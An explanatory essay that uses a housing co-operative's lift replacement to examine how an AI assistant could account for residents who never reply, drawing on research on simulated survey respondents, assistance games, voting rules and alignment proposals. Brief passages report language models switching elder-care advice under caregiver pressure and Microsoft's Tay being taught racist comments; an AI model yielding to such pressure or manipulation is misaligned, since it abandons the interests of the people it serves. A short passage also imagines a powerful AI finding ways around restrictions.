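On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, agents matched about 69 per cent of people's answers, while people repeated about 81 per cent of their own when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85. Earp and colleagues describe this result as an accuracy of about 85 per cent, approaching the consistency of people's own answers. That description makes the result sound better than it was, because the agents gave the wrong answer to almost a third of the questions.

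The method also requires a two-hour interview with the person. It might help with the resident in hospital if they had given one before the stroke, but not with the subtenant, whom nobody has interviewed. When Park and colleagues gave agents only demographic facts, the ratio fell to 0.71.

Later results are less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing people's answers with those of models given detailed information about each person. The correlation between a person's answers and their model's was about 0.2 on average. The models did better for participants who were educated, well paid and politically moderate. If that pattern holds elsewhere, simulated answers will be least accurate for many of the people most often missing from surveys.

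Models also make groups look too uniform. Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) showed this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, which compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They trace the problem to training, which teaches a model to produce likely text and so favours a group's most common answers over the full range. Most text also doesn't state who wrote it, so a model asked to speak as a member of a group may draw on what outsiders say about that group.

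Suppose that 70 per cent of people over 80 would prefer night work to a six-week closure. If the assistant simulates eight residents over 80 and gives each the most likely answer, it will report eight votes for night work, when it should expect between five and six. If those eight are added to the 12 real replies, the board will see the closure lose by 11 to nine, with eight of the 20 votes based on a single guess about people over 80.

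A model can predict a group's average choices accurately without predicting each person's accurately. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that earlier work predicted average patient choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, and that it was unclear whether models could capture differences between individuals. A developer might reasonably use simulated residents to find confusing questions in a survey before sending it out, but counting their answers as votes would require much more accuracy.

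A digital representative takes part in the decision itself. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Daniel Jarrett and colleagues consider someone well represented if the group reaches the same outcome as it would have with that person present. They trained language models to stand in for people in groups that were looking for a statement everyone could accept, and found the approach feasible.

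This is a sensible test across many decisions, but it can be too easy to pass in a single decision. With nine households for the closure and three against, a representative of the resident in hospital could vote either way without changing the result, so it would pass even if it said the opposite of what the resident wanted. The resident might also have changed the discussion by mentioning something that isn't in their old messages.

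### What would everyone agree to?

Contractualists ask which arrangement the affected people would accept if they could negotiate. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), Sydney Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems should approximate such agreements. Negotiating takes a lot of time and resources, and so does simulating a negotiation in full. A system should therefore choose among several methods according to the stakes and the time available. To move an inspection by a day, it could apply a familiar rule, such as giving people notice. For a six-week closure, it should work out what each household stands to gain or lose and look for terms they could all accept.

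Looking for an agreement that everyone affected would accept can produce better plans than counting predicted votes. A majority of residents might choose to close their building's elevator, but a household that can't use the stairs would accept the closure only with a stair lift or somewhere else to stay. An assistant that looks for an agreement has to find something to offer that household.

The result depends heavily on what happens if the parties don't agree. Suppose that closing the lift in March would save the other residents £4,000 but cost one disabled resident £3,000 for six weeks in a hotel. If the closure needs that resident's agreement, the others must offer compensation of some amount $p$. A standard model of bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, chooses the amount that maximises the product of the two sides' gains:

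$$(p-3{,}000)\times(4{,}000-p)$$

The answer is £3,500, which leaves each side £500 better off. But if the board can go ahead without an agreement, the other residents will get their £4,000 anyway and have no reason to offer anything. So whether the resident gets £3,500 or nothing depends on whether the assistant assumes the board needs an agreement.

Many contractualists would imagine a negotiation between free and equal people, in which nobody can exploit someone else's weak position. That is fairer, but the assistant or its designers must then decide what equality requires, which is a large part of what the residents disagree about. The assistant also has to know what the absent people want before it can bargain for them, so it still depends on surrogates and predictions.

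A hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If a resident would have accepted £3,500, that may help show that the plan is fair to them, but the board can't say that they accepted it. It would be more honest to present the terms as the assistant's proposal and let anyone who can answer reject them.

### Testing a claim to speak for the silent

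A proxy can be accurate and still not be entitled to speak for someone. Brito Vieira's tests of domination and displaced involvement help explain why. They require a proxy to respond to people's interests and leave them some part in what it does in their name. In *Representing Silence in Politics*, she lets representatives depart from what people believe is good for them, but only if the representatives answer objections and give reasons.

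She applies the tests to politicians who claim to speak for a "silent majority". Richard Nixon used the phrase against anti-war protesters, while Black Power groups in Chicago presented themselves as the city's real silenced majority. Roy Wilkins, who led the civil rights organisation NAACP, appealed to a "silent middle" of black Americans against the militants. Alexis de Tocqueville had observed in the 19th century that parties without a majority among voters look for one among people who abstained, and then among people who weren't allowed to vote.

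Claims to speak for silent people are hard to disprove because the supposed supporters have said nothing. Brito Vieira doesn't reject all such claims, since people who have been shut out may need somebody to speak for them before they can organise. She imagines a Black Power leader who runs for office in Chicago while organising communities, supporting political education and building coalitions. The people this leader claims to represent gain ways to act and to disagree. She contrasts this with Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, in which he told Americans "I am your voice" and said that he alone could fix the country's problems. In her view, this made them passive followers and gave them nothing specific to hold him to.

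A Trump supporter could reply that millions of people took part by voting for him. Brito Vieira thinks a vote communicates very little about what people want, and her test is whether they have a continuing chance to answer back. People will often disagree about whether a politician offers that chance, so the tests are more useful for guiding investigation than for settling political arguments.

If the lift co-operative's board claimed that the quiet households were on its side, it would fail both tests. It would be using their silence for its own purposes, and they would have no part in the claim unless they spoke up to deny it.

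A model that stands in for the resident in hospital could do better. To avoid domination, it would have to present the resident's needs even when they are inconvenient for the board, and show the evidence for its claims so that the daughter or a doctor could correct them. Involvement is less of a problem while the resident is unconscious, because they couldn't take part anyway. Once they can communicate, even just by pointing to a calendar, consulting the model instead would displace them. The board might still prefer the model because it answers immediately and is always available.

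The model's advice might also shift toward the wishes of whoever is talking to it. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested language models on questions about the care of older people. By the fifth turn of the conversation, the models had switched their advice in 15.2 per cent of cases when the caregiver was neutral and in 44.7 per cent when the caregiver preferred an inferior option. The figures were almost the same when patients expressed the preference themselves. A son who kept insisting that his father would be fine on the stairs might therefore stop the father's digital representative from requesting a stair lift. The co-operative could reduce this risk by having the model record the father's needs before the son joins the conversation.

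A model has no such role with the resident who refused to take part as a protest. It might predict perfectly which plan the resident prefers, and it might even get them a better deal. But it would supply the participation they deliberately withheld, so it would fail the test of displaced involvement. An accurate simulation of the resident would also refuse to take part. The assistant can still protect the resident's interests, as it would anyone's, without claiming that they have a representative in the discussion.

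Brito Vieira mentions parties in Spain that stood for election in order to leave their seats empty, and won some local seats in Catalonia. The empty seats made voters' rejection of all the other candidates visible in the council chamber, and nobody claimed to know what else those voters wanted. A line in the minutes recording the protester's refusal would do much the same.

### Children, future people and animals

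Some affected people have never been able to answer and may never be. The baby on the fifth floor has left no instructions and made no past decisions that could show what they would choose. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a question about what the patient would have decided and a claim that others ought to follow that decision. The question has no answer for a baby, so the parents have to consider the baby's best interests.

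An older child, such as a seven-year-old, can't evaluate a building contract but may care very much about getting to dance lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that people who have never had the capacity to decide can still have personal values, and that a surrogate should consider these when judging their best interests. The assistant could ask the child what they would miss during the closure and leave the choice of plan to the adults.

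The lift may last 30 years, so it will also affect future residents, some of whom haven't been born yet. They will probably want a lift that is safe, cheap to repair and wide enough for a wheelchair, and the assistant can include those needs without simulating anyone's opinions. It is harder to make sure that somebody defends those needs when a cheaper lift would suit all the current residents. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions. The co-operative could similarly ask one person to speak for future residents at its meetings, ideally someone who expects to still live there when the lift needs repairs.

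Animals can show what they like and dislike, but they can't authorise anyone to speak for them. If a resident's old dog refuses to climb the stairs, that is good evidence about the stairs but not about the contract, and the dog can't complain if its owner misunderstands. Babies and people who don't yet exist can't authorise or correct a proxy either, so proxies for any of them need someone else to check their work. A vet could contradict an owner who said the dog would manage, and a doctor could contradict a baby's parents.

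## How should the system decide when some input never comes?

The co-operative can't keep its old lift until every resident has answered or has a good proxy, so the assistant will have to recommend a plan with some answers missing. How it handles those missing answers may determine which plan wins. Formal models of AI assistance offer limited help with this because most assume that everyone acts.

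### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model of a machine that serves a person without knowing what the person wants. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what produces it. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a version with many rounds, each of which has three steps:

1. The person learns what they want in that round and acts.
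2. The machine sees the action, but not what the person wants, and responds.
3. Both receive the reward, which depends on what the person wanted and on both actions.

The machine also sees the size of the reward, so over time it can learn what the person's actions mean. If both use suitable learning methods, they will eventually earn at least 63 per cent of what the best pair of fixed strategies would have earned.

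The assistant could count doing nothing as one of a person's actions. If a resident ignored a monthly question about the stairwell lights, the assistant could try different settings and learn from the results. But it will replace the lift only once, and it may never hear how a silent resident managed without a lift.

The model also assumes that people know they are taking part. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person and the machine take turns, and both know what the machine believed at the start. The subtenant may not know that the assistant exists, so the assistant can learn nothing from the subtenant's failure to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an assistant should also estimate a person's attention, workload and availability, whereas assistance games focus on preferences. That might stop the assistant from treating a resident who is in hospital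 like one who doesn't care.

### Assistance games with several principals

*AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the one-person game to a setting with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. Adding a second person creates a different difficulty, because people want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, let several people act first, each showing what they want. The machine then chooses the course of action $\tau$ that maximises the sum of their payoffs:

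$$\max_\tau\ \big[R_1(\tau)+R_2(\tau)+\dots+R_N(\tau)\big]$$

Here $R_i(\tau)$ measures how good $\tau$ is for person $i$, and the machine has to infer it from that person's behaviour. Because the machine serves the group while each person looks after their own interests, people may gain by acting as though they want something other than what they do.

A 1978 theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows how hard this is to prevent. A procedure is "straightforward" if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard showed that, under broad conditions, every straightforward procedure is a lottery between procedures that allow only two outcomes and procedures in which one person decides, neither of which a co-operative choosing among three plans would want.

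Suppose three households vote on whether to close the lift, spread the work over several months, or do the work at night. The plan with the most votes wins, and a random draw settles a tie. One household values night work at 0.6, the slow plan at 0.4 and the closure at 0. It knows that one of the others will vote for the closure and the other for the slow plan. If it votes honestly for night work, the three plans tie and it gets 0.33 on average. If it pretends to prefer the slow plan, that plan wins and it gets 0.4.

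Now suppose each household must first live with its own choice for a trial period that matters to it as much as the final plan. Honesty is then worth 0.6 + 0.33 = 0.93, and pretending is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a later paper also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, build on this effect. They call a mechanism "collegial" if people get a large enough part of their payoff from their own actions. For a single choice with whole-number payoffs from 0 to $M$, people who don't choose what is best for themselves lose at least 1, and they can gain at most $M$ from the machine's response. If their own action matters to them more than $M$ times as much as the machine's, they cannot benefit from lying. With three voters and three options, giving the person's action and the machine's equal importance cuts the share of possible preferences for which strategic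 voting helps from a third to a ninth.

Their real-world example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences.

The condition is hard to meet, however, because people's own actions must matter more to them than the machine's. That is unlikely when an assistant is about to close the only lift for six weeks.

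Honest behaviour can also reveal too little. If one household values three plans at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle plan has the highest total but is nobody's favourite, so a machine couldn't identify it from their first choices alone. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people choose repeatedly and rewarding them only for options they haven't chosen before, so that they reveal their second and third choices too.

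### What does the model assume of someone who never acts?

Both papers assume that everyone demonstrates what they want. If someone doesn't, the sum contains a term the machine can't estimate, and the designers have to decide how to handle it. They could drop the person, which treats them as having no interests. They could treat inaction as a demonstration, which would repeat the mistake of judging need from the log of lift journeys. Or they could have the machine consider everything the person might want and maximise the expected total. Fickinger and colleagues show that this works when the machine is uncertain about people's payoffs, but for someone who has never acted, the result would depend entirely on the designers' initial guess.

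In one version of the model, the machine can choose who acts next. It could give the frightened resident a turn, but the resident would still need a safe way to use it. That version also assumes that each person's payoffs across the options add up to the same total. This limits how much more one person can have at stake than another, so the model would understate the difference between a resident stranded by the closure and a neighbour annoyed by it.

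*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) explicitly models passive people. It describes a "manager agent", an AI system that divides a project into tasks, assigns them to people and other AI systems, and monitors progress for a stakeholder who set the goal. An active stakeholder is a player in the model, with their own observations, actions and payoffs. A passive stakeholder can instead be modeled as part of the environment, like the weather in a model of farming. They then choose no actions, but their preferences can still change and still affect the manager's reward.

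This is better than dropping silent people because their preferences still count, though the manager may be unable to observe them. Masters and colleagues also describe a passive stakeholder as someone who gives the manager full control. That fits the resident who wrote that the others should decide, but the frightened resident has given nobody control and might act if it were safe. An assistant that treated this resident as part of the environment would have no reason to make acting safe.

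### Four rules for one decision

Suppose the co-operative has narrowed its options to two plans. Plan A closes the lift for six weeks. Plan B spreads the work over several months and keeps the lift running on most days. Compared with keeping the old lift, Plan A is worth +2 to each of the nine households that replied in favour and −1 to each of the three that replied against. It makes no difference to most of the eight silent households, but it might be worth −40 to one of them because somebody there can't manage the stairs. Let $p$ be the chance that there is such a household. Plan B is worth +0.5 to all 20 households.

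| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only the answers | 9 × 2 − 3 × 1 = 15 | 12 × 0.5 = 6 | A |
| Give silent households the respondents' average | 20 × 1.25 = 25 | 20 × 0.5 = 10 | A |
| Use expected value | 15 − 40p | 10 | A if p is below 0.125 |
| Assume the worst | 15 − 40 = −25 | 10 | B |

Counting only the answers is simple and requires no guesswork, but it gives the silent households no weight. It also rewards a board for making it hard to object. If the three opponents hadn't replied either, Plan A's lead would have grown from 9 points to 13.5.

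Assigning the respondents' average to silent households includes everyone, but it requires inventing answers. Ten of Plan A's 25 points come from the silent households, none of which gains anything from it. Each additional silent household adds 0.75 points to Plan A's lead, so the side that is ahead among the replies has an incentive to claim silent support. Here that claim would be false, because all eight silent households would do better under Plan B. If everyone voted for the plan that served them best, B would win by 11 to nine.

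Expected value makes the best use of what the assistant knows, but the answer depends on $p$. If silence raised $p$ from one in ten to one in six, as in the stair lift example, the choice would change from A to B. A board that prefers Plan A therefore has a reason to estimate $p$ low. Repeated decisions also increase the risk. Ten decisions that each carry a 10 per cent chance of such a loss have a 65 per cent chance of causing at least one, and the same household may be at risk every time.

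The gains of a large enough group can even outweigh a loss that is sure to happen. If 40 households instead of nine each gained 2 from Plan A, it would beat Plan B by 37 to 25.5, even though someone was sure to lose 40.

Assuming the worst avoids this problem and doesn't require an estimate of $p$. But an assistant could use this rule to reject any option, including doing nothing, because it can imagine a serious harm from each. A silent resident might work at night and be unable to sleep through months of drilling under Plan B, or somebody might get trapped in the old lift if the co-operative did nothing. The rule also gives people an incentive to stay silent. A household that would lose 1 under Plan A would see the plan go ahead if it said so, but it could say nothing and let the assistant assume a loss of 40.

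Fickinger and colleagues mention another alternative to adding up payoffs, making the worst-off person as well off as possible. This would favour Plan B even if the assistant looked only at the replies, since the worst result among them is −1 under Plan A and +0.5 under Plan B. But if Plan B left a single household 0.1 worse off, the rule would mean keeping the old lift, even though the other 19 households would gain 9.5 between them.

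Thomas Cederborg describes an extreme form of this paralysis in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025). He argues that in a large group of people, anything a powerful AI did, including doing nothing, would make somebody worse off. An AI restricted to options that make nobody worse off would therefore have no permissible options.

### Quorums and the status quo

Many organisations require a minimum turnout, or quorum, before a vote counts. If the co-operative required replies from 13 households, the nine-to-three vote for the closure would be invalid. But if a thirteenth household replied to oppose the closure, the vote would become valid and the closure would win by nine to four. A quorum can therefore encourage opponents to stay silent, and the assistant couldn't tell them from people who missed the email.

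Requiring a minimum number of votes in favour avoids this. Suppose a plan passes if it has more supporters than opponents and at least eight of the 20 households support it. Voting against the plan can then never help it. The choice of minimum can still decide the outcome, since the closure would pass with a minimum of eight and fail with a minimum of ten.

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) analyses a rule that adds imaginary votes for the status quo, in proportion to the number of votes cast. The rule also gives some protection against sybils, which are fake or duplicate voters. With 12 replies, adding two-thirds as many imaginary votes gives the old lift eight extra votes, so the closure loses by 11 to nine. Adding one-third as many gives the old lift four extra votes, and the closure wins by nine to seven.

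The number of imaginary votes sets the balance between what Meir and colleagues call safety, the ability of genuine active voters to keep the status quo, and liveness, their ability to change it. They prove that no rule can offer a better balance if any group of people might be missing. A better balance is possible if the voters are a random sample.

Safety can greatly reduce liveness when turnout is low. Meir and colleagues mention a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people took part. If the system had added one imaginary vote against every proposal for each missing person, each proposal would have started with about 59,200 votes against it and could have received at most about 4,800 in favour.

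Keeping the status quo is also a choice with consequences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes an assistance game in which a machine can take a new action, defer to the person or do nothing. If it does nothing, the person gets whatever the status quo is worth to them. An old lift that keeps breaking down may be worth little to someone on the fifth floor, and a rule that keeps it in place favours the people who can manage without it.

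The MPAC protocol, which coordinates agents with different principals, also protects the status quo. If nobody resolves a conflict before a deadline, the protocol blocks further changes to whatever is in dispute. Qian and colleagues include a procedure for forcing such conflicts closed, so that a missing decision doesn't block the work indefinitely.

Their protocol also distinguishes agents that sign off from agents that go silent. An agent that signs off can withdraw its plans, transfer them or let them expire. If an agent stops sending signals without signing off, the protocol suspends its plans, and another agent needs approval to take them over. The lift assistant similarly needs to distinguish a waiver from unexplained silence.

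### Reversible steps, protected minimums and later review

The assistant can sometimes learn more by taking a small step that the co-operative can reverse. Suppose it arranges a two-day closure before committing to six weeks. If the harm to someone who can't manage the stairs is proportional to the length of the closure, the trial would cost that household 1.9 instead of 40. If the trial reveals such a household, the co-operative can switch to Plan B. Otherwise, it can continue with Plan A. Assuming the trial costs nobody else anything, the expected total is

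$$(1-p)\times15+p\times(10-1.9)=15-6.9p$$

With $p$ at 0.2, this is 13.6, compared with 10 for Plan B and 7 for going straight to Plan A.

The advantage depends on noticing the household in trouble. Someone who fears the chair might endure two days indoors without complaining. If the trial revealed the household only half the time, the expected total would fall to 10.1, hardly better than Plan B. Harm also isn't always proportional to time, since one day without a lift could make someone miss an important hospital appointment. Somebody independent of the board should therefore visit the flats before and during the trial.

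A protected minimum limits what a plan may do to anyone, however much the others gain. The co-operative might decide that everyone must be able to get in and out of their home throughout the work. Suppose a temporary stair lift and a helper would cost the building 4 in total and prevent the loss of 40. If the co-operative provides both without waiting for a request, Plan A is worth 11, which is more than Plan B's 10 whatever the value of $p$. The assistant can then recommend Plan A without knowing whether anyone is at risk.

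This protects the frightened resident and the subtenant without requiring them to speak. It also gives nobody a reason to stay silent, because people get the same protection whether they answer or not.

However, the minimum has to be fairly modest. A rule that nobody may lose anything would rule out Plan A because of its three opponents, and with more people it would lead to the paralysis that Cederborg describes. The minimum should also cover specific harms, and the co-operative should agree on it before anyone knows which plan it will block.

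In the model by Masters and colleagues, a protected minimum would be a "hard constraint", which must always hold. But stating a constraint doesn't guarantee that an AI system will meet it. When they tested AI managers built on GPT-5 in 20 simulated projects, the managers had difficulty achieving the goal, meeting the constraints and finishing quickly all at once.

A later review can correct mistakes if there is still time to change something. By the fifth week of a six-week closure, there may be no quick way to reopen the lift. The co-operative should review the plan after the first week, set aside some money for extra help, and let anyone who was absent earlier raise problems. The review should include visits to households that never answered. The findings would also improve the assistant's estimate of $p$ for the next decision.

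For the lift, it seems best to rule out plans that fall short of the protected minimum, choose among the rest by expected value, and run a trial if practical. The board should publish its estimate of $p$ so that residents can challenge it. A minimum number of votes in favour is still useful for irreversible changes, since a good expected value doesn't show that enough people agreed.

### Should people have special influence over how an AI treats them?

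Even with a protected minimum, the group still decides how much protection each person gets. Cederborg thinks individuals need more control than that, at least over an AI so powerful that nobody could stop it. He imagines an AI that takes its goals from billions of people, including an ordinary man named Steve.

1. The AI would be very good at getting whatever it wanted for Steve, and at finding ways around any restrictions.
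2. What matters most to Steve is therefore what the AI wants for him.
3. As one person among billions, Steve has almost no influence over this unless the designers give him some.
4. Without that influence, he has no good reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him.

Cederborg concludes that each person needs meaningful influence over the preferences an AI adopts about them. He regards this as necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

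The fourth step is the least certain, since most people may wish Steve well. Cederborg supports it with examples of reasonable-sounding rules that lead to very bad outcomes. Suppose an AI always chooses the option that would win a majority vote against each alternative. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and slightly preferred to hurt the other 49 per cent, the AI would hurt that 49 per cent.

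Another example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that does roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. In this version, people's representatives negotiate on the assumption that a randomly chosen person will decide if they can't agree. Anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others can then demand concessions in return for not doing so. A comment on Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, quotes Yudkowsky agreeing that this is reason enough not to have the representatives negotiate on that assumption.

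Another commenter replied that real fanatics are rare and that designers could exclude them. Cederborg answered that even without fanatics, Steve would have no meaningful say in the AI's goals for him. That is true, but Steve's lack of control doesn't show that the AI would probably treat him badly.

The main objection to special influence is that it conflicts with what the group wants. Cederborg gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles. Everyone else wants the AI to change Dave so that he no longer enjoys it, and the AI could do this without side effects. An AI that followed the group would change Dave, while one that gave him influence over his own treatment would leave him alone. Cederborg sides with Dave, and most people probably would too. But if Dave's hobby were playing the drums at night, his neighbours would also have a claim.

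Most decisions about the lift are more like the drumming. Either plan affects how the assistant treats all 20 households, so giving each one a veto would risk the same deadlock as requiring everyone's consent. If each had only a little extra weight, the households that most needed the lift could still lose. Cederborg doesn't specify how much influence counts as meaningful, and he accepts that some cases are unclear.

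A narrower rule would be easier to apply. Each household could decide what the assistant does to it alone, such as recording a resident's illness or telling the neighbours about it. The whole building would decide everything else, subject to the protected minimum.

Even this influence does little for someone who never uses it. The assistant could leave a person's private affairs alone until they or a proxy answered. That would suit the protester, who wants nothing to do with the board's process, but the resident in hospital may need someone to arrange help before they come home.
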